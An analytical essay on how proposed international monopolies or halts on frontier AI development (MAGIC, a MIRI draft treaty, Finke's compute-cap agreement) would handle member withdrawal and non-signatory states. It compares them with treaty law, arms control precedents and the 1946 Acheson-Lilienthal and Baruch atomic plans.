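# Withdrawal Rights and Holdout States Under a Global Monopoly on Frontier AI

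## What it means to leave an AI monopoly, or to stay outside it

An AI monopoly is an arrangement under which only one body, or projects it approves, may develop frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. None exists, but several researchers have proposed one since 2023, usually as an international institution under a treaty. They fear that companies and states racing to build more capable systems may lose control of them or let them reach people who would use them to do great harm. A single developer would have no rivals to race, so it could stop if its work began to look dangerous.

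States that sign a treaty usually keep a right to leave, and some states never sign. Most treaties can work despite this, but a monopoly on frontier AI has more trouble because it lasts only as long as nobody else builds frontier AI. Its designers therefore have to decide whether a member may leave, what a departing member may take with it, and how members will treat the states outside. If no member may leave, the monopoly may be closer to a government than to an organisation that states belong to.

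### The MAGIC proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an early and strict version of an AI monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.) One highly secure facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully train advanced AI. Everywhere else, a moratorium would apply to training runs that used more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. They suggested a threshold of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP).

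Each signatory would order the cloud-computing providers on its territory to refuse training runs above the limit, and the signatories would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues expected this to require little new domestic infrastructure, since cloud providers already track the size of training runs for their own business. To make the ban last, signatories would also control hardware. They might keep a directory of AI chips, and they would refuse to export the chips, their design blueprints and the equipment to make them to non-signatories and to signatories that did not comply.

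In return, members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as medical breakthroughs, but not necessarily the research. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted broad participation in the moratorium but would restrict the most advanced work, with scientists in separate compartments, prison for those who broke confidentiality and non-compete clauses for those who left. Most members would therefore give up the right to train frontier AI and still not learn how the consortium trains it. A member that left would take mainly the chips, data centres and engineers it already had on its own soil. The host state is the exception, since the facility would stand on its territory. Hausenloy and colleagues mention Singapore as a possible neutral host.

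A limit of 10^24 FLOP is low by the standards of legislation. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP for "systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 for reporting duties under the Biden administration's executive order (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). Other proposals for a joint laboratory set different limits. Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would take over at 10^23 FLOP, with a ban on anything above 2.5 × 10^25, while Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues draw the line at a "tolerable" level of risk and give no number.

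The compute threshold matters to exit because more states could cross a lower one. Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower theirs over time, as better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. They cited an estimate by Lennart Heim, who researches computing power and AI policy, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a leading model.

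Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible and what laws and rules would enforce it. They imagine it starting with the United States and a few other states banning large training runs at home, and a treaty growing out of those bans. Their proposal contains no provision on withdrawal.

The official talks closest to this subject are far more modest. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026), and they later set the next round for 27 November (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation"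 of the technology (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

### Why one departure matters more here

Most treaties survive when a member leaves. The United States has twice left the Paris Agreement on climate change, and other parties' emissions cuts kept their value. A tonne of carbon dioxide that Germany does not emit does the same good whether or not the United States is a member.

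An AI monopoly has much less of this partial value. If a state with a large stock of chips leaves MAGIC and trains a model above the threshold, the monopoly ends at once, because there are now two developers. MAGIC was supposed to stop building whenever it could not prove its systems safe, but with a rival at work it would have to weigh every halt against the risk of falling behind. The race that the treaty was meant to end would start again, perhaps with MAGIC taking part. The departing state's system might also cause the catastrophe directly, and membership would protect nobody from it if the worst harms from AI would cross borders, as most advocates of such treaties believe.

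Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses a similar scenario to set the notice period for leaving a cap on training computation, a looser arrangement than a monopoly. The notice period is the time between a state's announcement that it will leave and the end of its obligations. In the scenario, a state outside the agreement that had been well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build the facilities. The signatories need to leave in time to stay ahead of it. Finke recommends 4 months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around 4 months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one takes 12.

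The figure is rough. Finke grants that it rests on present construction times and on the assumption that signatories can neither predict nor prevent an outsider's build-up. Still, in this scenario the outsider's progress alone gives each member a reason to withdraw, even though the outsider does nothing to them. Finke also concludes that if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, the agreement should have no withdrawal clause.

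The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had this fragility written into it. It limited the warships of the main naval powers, and after a minimum term any one of them could end the whole treaty by giving two years' notice, as Japan did. The provision makes sense for limits on relative strength, since no naval power wants to stay within limits that a competitor has abandoned.

The danger depends on who leaves. A state with no advanced chips, no data centres and no prospect of either could leave MAGIC with little effect. A model trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP is not necessarily dangerous either, since Hausenloy and colleagues themselves treat computation as a proxy for capability, and one that may weaken. The claim that a single outsider can undo the monopoly's purpose holds for a state that can train systems close to the consortium's own or beyond them. The danger then depends heavily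 on breakout time, which is how long a state needs to build the forbidden capability once it decides to.

### Leavers, holdouts and two senses of exit

The danger to the monopoly comes mainly from practical exit, which means leaving with the ability to do what the agreement forbade. Formal exit, the legal end of a state's membership, is weak evidence of that danger.

A state can leave in both senses at once. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, its obligations to Russia ended, and it had the industry and technology to build the missile defences that the treaty had restricted. A state can also leave in only one sense, as under a draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, which would let members leave but not keep their chips. A state that cheats in secret does not leave in either sense. Boris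 Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which his country had never left. Secret cheating could likewise end an AI monopoly while every state remained a member.

A leaver is a state that joined and then withdrew, while a holdout never joined. The United States is a leaver because it withdrew from the missile treaty. India is a holdout because it never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and it later built nuclear weapons. The remaining members can try to hold a leaver to any withdrawal terms it signed, but they have no such terms to invoke against a holdout.

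Under MAGIC, a state that left would end up in much the same position as one that never joined, because the leaver would no longer count as a complying signatory and would face the export controls. But those controls stop future shipments and don't affect chips already in the leaver's data centres, which it may have bought freely while it was a member in good standing. A holdout that members had cut off from the start would have to find chips elsewhere or learn to make them. So the leaver is probably the more urgent problem, at least at first, and the one that a treaty's drafters can do most about in advance.

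### What the law of treaties provides by default

Where a treaty is silent, general rules apply, mainly those in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). For outsiders the central rule is Article 34, under which a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. A holdout that trained a model above the threshold would not breach the MAGIC treaty, however many other states had signed it. Hausenloy and colleagues write that the consortium's exclusivity would make all other advanced AI development illegal, but a treaty alone could outlaw it only among signatories, so the ban would be worldwide only if every state signed. Export controls do not require the outsider's consent, because members impose them on their own companies.

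Article 54, which Finke quotes, gives members two ordinary ways out. A state may leave as the treaty provides, or it may leave at any time with the consent of all the parties after consultation, which means any other member can veto the second route.

Article 56 covers treaties with no clause on termination or withdrawal, and MAGIC as it stands would be one. Under the article, no party may withdraw unless the parties demonstrably intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A government that wanted to leave MAGIC would search the negotiating record for signs that the drafters had expected departures. Its opponents would reply that a worldwide ban with a single exempt laboratory is hardly the kind of commitment that implies a right to leave, since one departure could undermine it. The opponents seem to have the stronger argument, though a tribunal might disagree.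 A treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal comes close to forbidding it, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

Under Article 62, a party may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. Finke thinks one likely case would be an outside state with a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories.

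A member in that position would have a serious grievance but, it seems, a weak legal case. Negotiators who write export controls against non-signatories into a treaty have plainly foreseen that one might try to catch up. The member would also have the same obligation as on the day it signed, which is to train nothing above the threshold. That obligation would have become more burdensome, perhaps enormously so, but the article concerns the extent of the obligation. Drafters who want members to have a right to respond to a successful holdout would do better to include it in the treaty, as Finke recommends.

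### How often treaties allow exit, and how often states use it

Most of the comparable agreements contain a right to withdraw. Finke examined a group of arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave before then. Arms control treaties tend to use an extraordinary-events clause, which lets a state leave if it decides for itself that events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The table lists some of the agreements Finke describes.

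| Agreement | Condition for leaving | Notice | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | None, after a minimum term | 2 years | Japan |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Extraordinary events | 3 months | None |
| New START, on strategic nuclear arms (2010) | Extraordinary events | 3 months | None; Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty has expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | None, after three years in force | 1 year | United States, twice |
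| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Extraordinary events | 12 months | None |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has an extraordinary-events clause. Only North Korea has invoked it, and many other parties do not recognise that withdrawal. The 4 months' notice that Finke recommends for an AI agreement would be short. It falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

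Finke chose a small number of treaties for their likeness to an agreement on AI, so they cannot yield a rate of withdrawal for treaties in general. These treaties normally give members the right to leave, and members rarely use it. That should reassure the members of an AI monopoly less than the members of an ordinary treaty, because of which states left. The United States and Japan were among the states best able to build what the arms treaties restricted, and North Korea was on its way to a nuclear weapon. States with nothing to gain from leaving mostly stayed, but that is no evidence about the few departures that could end an AI monopoly.

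### The claim about sovereignty

If exit is forbidden, a state may feel too tightly bound and refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and so to prefer agreements with a plausible way out. But a right to leave that draws a powerful state into the monopoly also lets that state leave when its departure would do the most damage.

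The other objection is that the monopoly would become sovereign over its members if it forbade them to leave, as any organisation would. Sovereignty is final authority over a territory or a population. A state that can leave an organisation keeps that authority, even if it rarely uses it, because it obeys the organisation's rules only as long as it chooses to remain a member. If members could not leave the monopoly, it would have final authority over them, at least on frontier AI.

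The thesis needs more argument. Article 56 already binds states to some treaties that they may not leave, yet few people would call the bodies under those treaties sovereign. A treaty can also forbid exit without anyone having the power to enforce the ban. In the pessimistic case that Finke assumes, the great powers would face little beyond a loss of reputation if they broke the agreement, so a state that defied a ban on exit could still train its model. Finke contrasts this with proposals under which the signatories jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt AI development by withholding its key. A state that left under that arrangement could be unable to run its data centres.

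## A draft AI treaty that lets members leave but not keep their chips

A treaty can let members leave and still try to control what they can do afterwards. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take this approach in a draft treaty written for MIRI, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if anybody built it with current methods. Their draft therefore halts frontier development for everyone. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP, the limit suggested for MAGIC, and has no laboratory where the work continues, but the treaty's technical staff could allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology.

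So the draft creates no AI monopoly. Its exit terms are still relevant to one, because a single state that trained a forbidden system outside the agreement could defeat either a halt or a monopoly. A state might even gain more by leaving a halt, because no one else would be advancing, while a monopoly's own laboratory would keep advancing and might stay ahead. A halt could also turn into a monopoly. Scher and colleagues list the creation of a globally monitored AI development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, and states that set one up might well keep their existing exit terms.

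Scher and colleagues offer the draft as an illustration. They call many of its numbers guesses and acknowledge that governments still lack the political will to adopt it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also describes it as one example of such an agreement.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would hold most of the power and decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to place its large chip clusters in declared facilities under continuous monitoring. A cluster is large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. But by the time a member wanted to leave, the others would know where nearly all its AI hardware was and could disable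 it more easily.

### Leaving under Article XV

The agreement has no end date, but Article XV lets a member withdraw over extraordinary events, in wording taken from older arms control treaties. Unlike a state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the member does not have to explain what the events were.

The withdrawing state then gives the Technical Body 12 months' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a similar extraordinary-events clause, requires only 90 days, while the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. Scher and colleagues chose the longer period because the state has work to do before leaving.

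A state that leaves must give up its AI hardware. Supervised by the Technical Body and the Council's members, it must either transfer its large chip clusters abroad, to control approved by the Council, or make them permanently inoperable. It must do the same with other assets that could help build superintelligence, such as equipment for making advanced computer chips. The draft defines an advanced chip as any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes phone chips as well as AI chips. On a literal reading, a chip-making state would lose a large part of its semiconductor industry by leaving.

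During the same year, the leaver must help the other members certify that after withdrawal it will be unable to "develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". (Post-training is further training of an existing model.) But the withdrawal does not depend on the certificate. A leaver that refused to cooperate would breach the agreement while still a member, and at the end of the 12 months it would apparently still be out, with its chips. Article XV sets no penalty for this. Leavers only acknowledge that cooperation helps the other members avoid using Article XII, which covers the use of force.

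Even a member that cooperates when it withdraws could keep some useful chips. Sets of chips below the 16-chip line may stay outside monitored facilities, and Article XV does not clearly cover them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about 2 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A hundred such sets, pooled after withdrawal, would need about a week if they worked together efficiently. This gap in the treaty may be small, since Scher and colleagues do not expect many loose chips to remain once members have registered their clusters.

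A departing member's engineers are a harder problem, because inspectors cannot remove their knowledge. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has also been falling about threefold a year. Unless the draft's restrictions on research slowed that trend, a certificate that was sound at exit might not remain so for long.

The draft also takes precautions before anyone gives notice. Members need the Council's approval to buy chip-making equipment, and the Council first weighs the risk that the buyer will withdraw. The Council may also limit yearly AI chip production so that no member can stockpile enough to shorten its breakout time. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about a state that joins, builds a chip industry and then leaves, because its factories could keep replacing AI chips, which last only a few years.

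In a parallel version of the clause, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, an international agency approves the arrangements for a departing state's hardware, whereas in the MIRI draft the Executive Council does. A state that left because of a quarrel with Washington or Beijing would need both governments to agree on where its chips could go, or would have to destroy them.

### Force against leavers and holdouts

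Article XII of the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions", alone and without prior permission, if it has credible evidence that a state or another actor is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits, or is about to. The target may be a member or a non-member. The actions can include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the sanctions on North Korea after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

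Except in an emergency, members must try other measures, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, before using force. The force must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use the attack to annex territory, change a government or take resources. The attacker must also publish a statement identifying its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these requirements.

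These limits rely heavily on the good faith of the strongest members. The Council reviews each action only after it has begun and decides by consensus, so the United States could apparently block a finding against an American strike.

The offence is also broad. Under Article II, members must assume that unauthorised AI development above the training limits aims at superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A state that left the treaty and trained another model of that size would fall within the definition, even though DeepSeek-V3 had not endangered anyone. An attacker would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate.

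Article XV makes explicit that a state remains subject to Protective Actions after it withdraws. Leavers and holdouts therefore end up under the same prohibition:

| | Member | Leaver | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Breach of the treaty; risk of Protective Actions | No treaty duty; risk of Protective Actions | No treaty duty; risk of Protective Actions |
| Large chip clusters | Lawful in monitored facilities | Removal or destruction before exit | Existing stock, which wears out |
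| Buying AI chips from members | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Renting chips in member states | Possible, under monitoring | Possible, under monitoring, unless members tighten the rules | Possible, under monitoring, unless members tighten the rules |

A state that leaves at least agreed to this treatment when it joined, but members cannot give themselves the right to attack a holdout that never agreed to it. In *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament*, Koplow (2016) considered a similar disarmament treaty, under which a council could order military sanctions that no state could veto. He argued that states cannot avoid the UN Charter so easily, because under Article 103 the Charter prevails over other treaties.

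Scher and colleagues try to stay within the UN Charter by relying on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, but they argue that the scale and speed of the threat may require action before it arrives. A government that shared their view of superintelligence might accept this, though the government under attack presumably would not.

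The coalition would try to make force unnecessary by keeping outsiders short of chips. MIRI argues that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly every step in making advanced chips, so a holdout could not replace its old ones. Members would also ban imports of AI services from holdouts, and researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted purposes, and poorer members would get help with the costs.

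MIRI considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join, and concedes that a pause without global coverage cannot fully eliminate the danger. If members doubted they could stop an outsider's project, those with their own hardware might leave the agreement and join the race. MIRI also regards states that want to leave as an outsized risk, because members would probably hold most of the world's AI hardware.

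Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, would need a special arrangement because of its disputed status. It already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues would like it to accept similar inspections of its chip industry. An outsider could then follow the agreement's rules without becoming a member, but it would have no formal say in them.

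### Amendment by two governments

Ordinary members would not have much more say. Under Article XIV, the Council proposes amendments and circulates them to every member with its reasons, but they take effect as soon as the Council's own members agree. Other members may recommend amendments, which the Council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. Two governments are enough to pass an amendment until the Council admits others, although Scher and colleagues comment that revisions require substantial support from the parties.

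The draft treaty would bind members to amendments they had not accepted, which Article 40 of the Vienna Convention allows only if the treaty provides for it. Suppose the Council amended the agreement so that members could no longer run their most capable existing models, and Brazil objected. Brazil could comply, submit a recommendation or withdraw. Withdrawing would give it very little extra freedom over AI. The amendment would bind Brazil throughout the year of notice, and it would have to give up its large chip clusters before leaving. It would then face the threat of force if it trained above the limits.

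The Council could also amend the withdrawal clause, since Article XIV contains no exception for it. The United States and China could lengthen the notice period or abolish the right to leave, and the change would take effect before an objecting member had time to withdraw. Most members could therefore lose the right to leave without agreeing to it. The United States and China would each have a more secure right, because neither could lose it without its own vote.

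Scher and colleagues give only a few states a vote so that the agreement can respond quickly to changes in AI. Speed is a better reason to let the Council adjust technical limits, which Article III already allows, than to let two governments rewrite the terms of exit. Drafters could exempt Article XV from amendment, or delay any change to it for longer than the notice period so that objecting members could leave under the old terms.

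### Barriers stronger than a promise

The terms would probably constrain the two most powerful members least. If the United States gave notice, it would have to ship its chip clusters abroad or destroy them under Chinese supervision. If it refused, China could respond with sanctions, sabotage, or an attack on a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that effective barriers to withdrawal are hard to design, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

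They mention several stronger barriers to withdrawal. American and Chinese officials could agree to install kill switches in large chip clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's. Every new chip could have a lock that let it run only while several parties kept renewing its licence. If a state left, the others would stop approving its licences. Members could also place important hardware in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

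With any of these in place, the remaining members could disarm the leaver without its cooperation. Under a licence, the chips stop working if the other members do nothing, so nobody has to order a shutdown during a crisis. But a licence would cover only new chips, and a leaver could run its old ones until they wore out.

Kill switches could reach existing clusters sooner, but they would also let each government cripple the other's data centres in a dispute unrelated to AI. A state that planned to leave would have a strong incentive to find and disable the switches before it gave notice. If the hardware were kept in a third country, the host might refuse to hand it over or decide to use it.

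The technology is not ready either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Onni Aarne and others that ideal hardware controls, secure enough to withstand covert tampering by capable states, would take two to five years to develop. They say their own draft sticks to minimal deterrence, but Article VII would let inspectors require chips that the Council can disable remotely when it cannot verify compliance. If the Council used this power fully, it would have something close to a kill switch over every member, which would be hard to describe as minimal deterrence.

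### Finke's shorter term and quicker exit

Finke proposes a limit on training computation like the one in the MIRI draft, but with very different exit terms. The agreement would last 5 years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering the dangers of rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the 5 years, they could extend the agreement for another 2 years or let it end. In the meantime, a member could withdraw on 4 months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

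The notice periods differ because the withdrawal clauses have opposite purposes. Finke wants a member to be able to stay ahead of an outsider. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a departing member from resuming development at all, so their notice period must give it enough time to dismantle its hardware.

Suppose a member gives notice of withdrawal on 1 January, the same day that an outsider with enough chips for a training run at the limit starts building a data centre. If the outsider matches the fastest construction so far, about 4 months, its data centre will be ready around 1 May. The member is free to train by then under Finke's terms, but the MIRI draft binds it until the following January, by which time it has given up its chips. The MIRI draft makes sense only if the members are willing and able to stop the outsider, by force if necessary, while Finke assumes that they may not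 be.

If an outsider needed only Finke's 4 months to build, a member would have no margin. A member that took two months to discover the construction site could be two months late, although it might catch up quickly if it already had data centres running. If the outsider needed 12 months, as the fastest planned gigawatt-scale project does, the member would have plenty of time. A quick exit also helps a member that wants to start a race itself. A limit on training does not stop it from building data centres while still a member, so it could prepare for years and begin a training run that the treaty forbids on the day its notice expired. The other members would have only the 4-month notice period to respond.

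A dissatisfied member can also get out by refusing to extend the agreement when its fixed term ends. Finke recognises that developers who expect an agreement to lapse will prepare for that day, and suggests that an extension might need approval from only some signatories. That would make the agreement more durable but, like the Council's power of amendment, it would force a minority to accept terms that others had chosen.

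Some of the treaty history in Finke's paper is wrong. It gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three; six is correct for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The paper also puts Japan's notice under the Washington Naval Treaty at the end of a 24-year period, though it earlier gives the minimum term as about 14 years. The earlier figure is right, since Japan gave notice in December 1934 and the treaty ended at the close of 1936. These errors do not affect the reasoning behind the 4 months, but 4 months is slightly longer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period, not shorter.

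The naval treaty matters more to Finke's view that an agreement needs no withdrawal clause if no outsider can develop frontier AI. Finke bases this partly on the treaty's relative success and partly on disputes over withdrawals from the missile and non-proliferation treaties. But the naval treaty allowed withdrawal, and it ended when Japan withdrew, so it is better evidence for a long minimum term than for banning exit. Finke's condition also covers only one reason to leave. Even if no outsider could develop frontier AI, a member might want to withdraw because another member was cheating or because it no longer thought AI so dangerous.

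### Whether a great power would sign

After *New Report* (Barnett, Scher and colleagues, 2025) presented the MIRI draft on an online forum, a reader objected that no superpower would accept it, because a superpower would be giving up power that it could never take back if the new body succeeded. The reader also called the withdrawal terms undercooked and thought it wildly unrealistic for signatories to regulate states that had not signed.

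One of the draft's authors replied that the team had no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and that he had little confidence in the ones it chose. He thought the surrounding incentives mattered more. The agreement would exist only if at least some world leaders were seriously worried about superintelligence, and those leaders would already be working to keep AI hardware away from non-members. A state could join and have chips to run existing models, or stay out and either go without chips or risk having its projects disrupted, so neither refusing to sign nor withdrawing would look very attractive.

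That answer is reasonable for a state facing an established coalition but, as the reader replied, it works less well for the founders. If China proposed the agreement, the United States could accuse it of trying to slow American companies down, and no coalition would yet exist to cut off American chips. An American president would have to persuade politicians and business leaders to give up a lead because of a danger that many of them might doubt. The author's answer therefore depends on both governments coming to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other, and at about the same time.

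The objection is also less accurate about the founders than about other members. The United States and China would each have a veto over the Technical Body's decisions and over every amendment, so they would not be handing power to an independent body. They would give up a great deal if they obeyed Article XV when they withdrew, but no one could easily make them obey it. Smaller members would have no veto, and the Council could change their right to leave without their consent.

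## The 1946 plans for international ownership of atomic energy

Governments have negotiated over one monopoly much like MAGIC. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take over every dangerous step in making them. The talks took place in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a twelve-state body that the General Assembly had created that January.

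The proposal for international ownership began as advice to the American Secretary of State. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) described an agency that would own the world's uranium and run the plants that turn it into bomb material. Five consultants wrote the report, which is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report after Dean Acheson, whose committee appointed them, and David Lilienthal, who chaired them. The best known of the five was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the war.

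### Ownership instead of inspection

The consultants began with a simpler idea, in which states would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. They rejected it unanimously. Most of the work of producing fuel for a power station is also work towards a bomb, so inspectors at a lawful plant would have to guess what its owner intended. They would also need to be numerous, with about 300 for a single uranium-enrichment plant of one type, and they would fall behind the science if they did nothing except inspect. (The Non-Proliferation Treaty, a later and weaker arrangement, nevertheless relies on inspecting plants that states own.)

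Under the consultants' plan, an Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and reactors that make plutonium, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would break the rules, whatever the uranium was for. The training ban in the MAGIC proposal would likewise apply whatever the developer intended.

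States and companies would keep the activities that could not easily lead to a bomb, including radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors and, after some years, power reactors. The Authority would license the reactors and lease them "denatured" fuel, which a state could use in a weapon only after purifying it, a difficult process. The consultants estimated that about half of all atomic power would come from the Authority's own plants and half from the safer, licensed reactors. They wanted to centralise no more than security required, so that states would not feel they were giving up too much.

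Barnard and colleagues knew that new discoveries would change which work was safe and which was dangerous. They expected the Authority to keep reviewing the distinction, but left open which changes would need the approval of individual states. They were more confident about uranium, because no other natural material could sustain a chain reaction. Advanced chips have a similar role in the AI proposals, although a determined state can learn to make them, whereas producing uranium requires deposits.

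### Geographic balance as insurance

The consultants allowed for the possibility that the arrangement would fail. They required that, if it did, a country such as the United States should still be relatively secure compared with any other. The obvious danger was that a government would seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The Authority could post guards, but these would do little to stop the host country's army.

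The 1946 plans called for spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries so that no state could gain much by seizing its share. The charter would probably include a systematic plan for their location. Dangerous plants would go to countries chosen for strategic reasons, even if others needed the electricity more, and each host could then choose a site within its borders. If one host seized its plants, the others could respond because they would have similar plants on their own territory.

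The Authority would also slow a seizing state by keeping stockpiles small, storing material in forms unsuitable for bombs where it could, and designing its plants to pose as little danger as possible. With these precautions, the consultants estimated in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Famous Trials text), a state would need "a year or more" after a seizure to produce enough weapons to influence a war. A state that diverted the fuel from one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

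A host country could leave in practice by seizing the plants on its territory, but the consultants proposed no withdrawal right, notice period or procedure for leaving. They also did not expressly forbid withdrawal, and they left the charter to negotiators. Their insurance would work whether or not the departure was lawful, because the other hosts would have their own plants.

The MIRI draft addresses the same danger by requiring a withdrawing state to give up its chips. The 1946 design would let the state keep whatever it had seized and ensure that others had as much. It would therefore need neither the state's cooperation nor an attack on its territory, which is a considerable advantage when that state is a great power.

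But by spreading the plants, the Authority would also have shortened every host's breakout time. In June 1946 the American government publicly estimated that a country without any plants would need several years to build a bomb, while one that seized a plant might need only 12 months. Countries without a plant would have had to trust that one of the hosts would protect them. If a host had seized a plant, the hosts would probably have started an arms race from roughly equal positions, and that prospect deters a government only if it doubts that it would win. A joint AI project could spread its data centres among its members for the same reason, but the other members would be safe only if a seized data centre also took a long time to become dangerous.

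The balance would have come late, because the working plants would be in the United States until the Authority had built others elsewhere. Barnard and colleagues assured their government that this would leave it in a favourable position if the plan collapsed during the transition. However, the United States would begin sharing its knowledge sooner. If the Authority failed, it could take back the plants on its soil but not what it had explained to Soviet physicists. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country as much as a year if it was five years from a bomb.

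### What Baruch changed

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American plan and trusted him to defend American interests. Baruch spoke to the commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority, its monopoly on weapons research and the geographic balance. He insisted less on ownership, allowing that the Authority might manage some dangerous activities without owning them.

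Baruch's largest addition was a set of treaty penalties for illegally possessing a bomb or bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, or running dangerous projects without its licence. The consultants had treated a seizure mainly as a warning that would give other countries time to protect themselves, but Baruch also wanted it to be an international crime.

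Baruch also wanted to prevent any state from blocking the punishment. Under the UN Charter, each of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can veto enforcement measures. He proposed that the veto should not protect any state, including the United States, that broke the atomic agreement. He argued that a long debate could use up the warning time, because a state that had prepared in secret might have a bomb much sooner than 12 months after a seizure.

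Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate control system was working and the punishments were in place. The consultants had left the schedule for giving up the stockpile to international negotiation, while Acheson's committee had reserved for the American government the decision on when to stop making bombs. Baruch settled both questions in his own country's favour.

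Baruch said nothing about withdrawal. A member that kept the plants on its soil when it left would presumably have committed the crime of seizure, if the treaty still bound it. If it left without the plants and later started its own programme, the Authority would find punishment harder to justify, because the state would no longer be a member.

The ban on vetoes may also have achieved little. If the Soviet Union had seized a plant and refused to return it, the other powers would have had to choose between accepting this and risking a war, whatever the voting rule. They might not have needed a vote anyway. In its first report, of December 1946, the commission recognised that a grave violation could give rise to the right of self-defence under the Charter, which a state can use without the Council's permission.

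### The Soviet answer

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and settling the controls afterwards. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) was of indefinite duration and open to states outside the United Nations. Its parties would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations severely (National Library of New Zealand, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*). Only the United States had any stocks, so it would have given up its whole arsenal before anyone could verify that the Soviet Union was not building one.

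Gromyko thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He argued that no inspection could guarantee peace and that the only real guarantee was cooperation between nations (Papers Past, *Atomic Energy Control*). He would leave any sanctions to the Security Council, where his government had a veto. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) objected that this amounted to a ban with no inspection or sanctions unless the Council approved them, which seemed unlikely.

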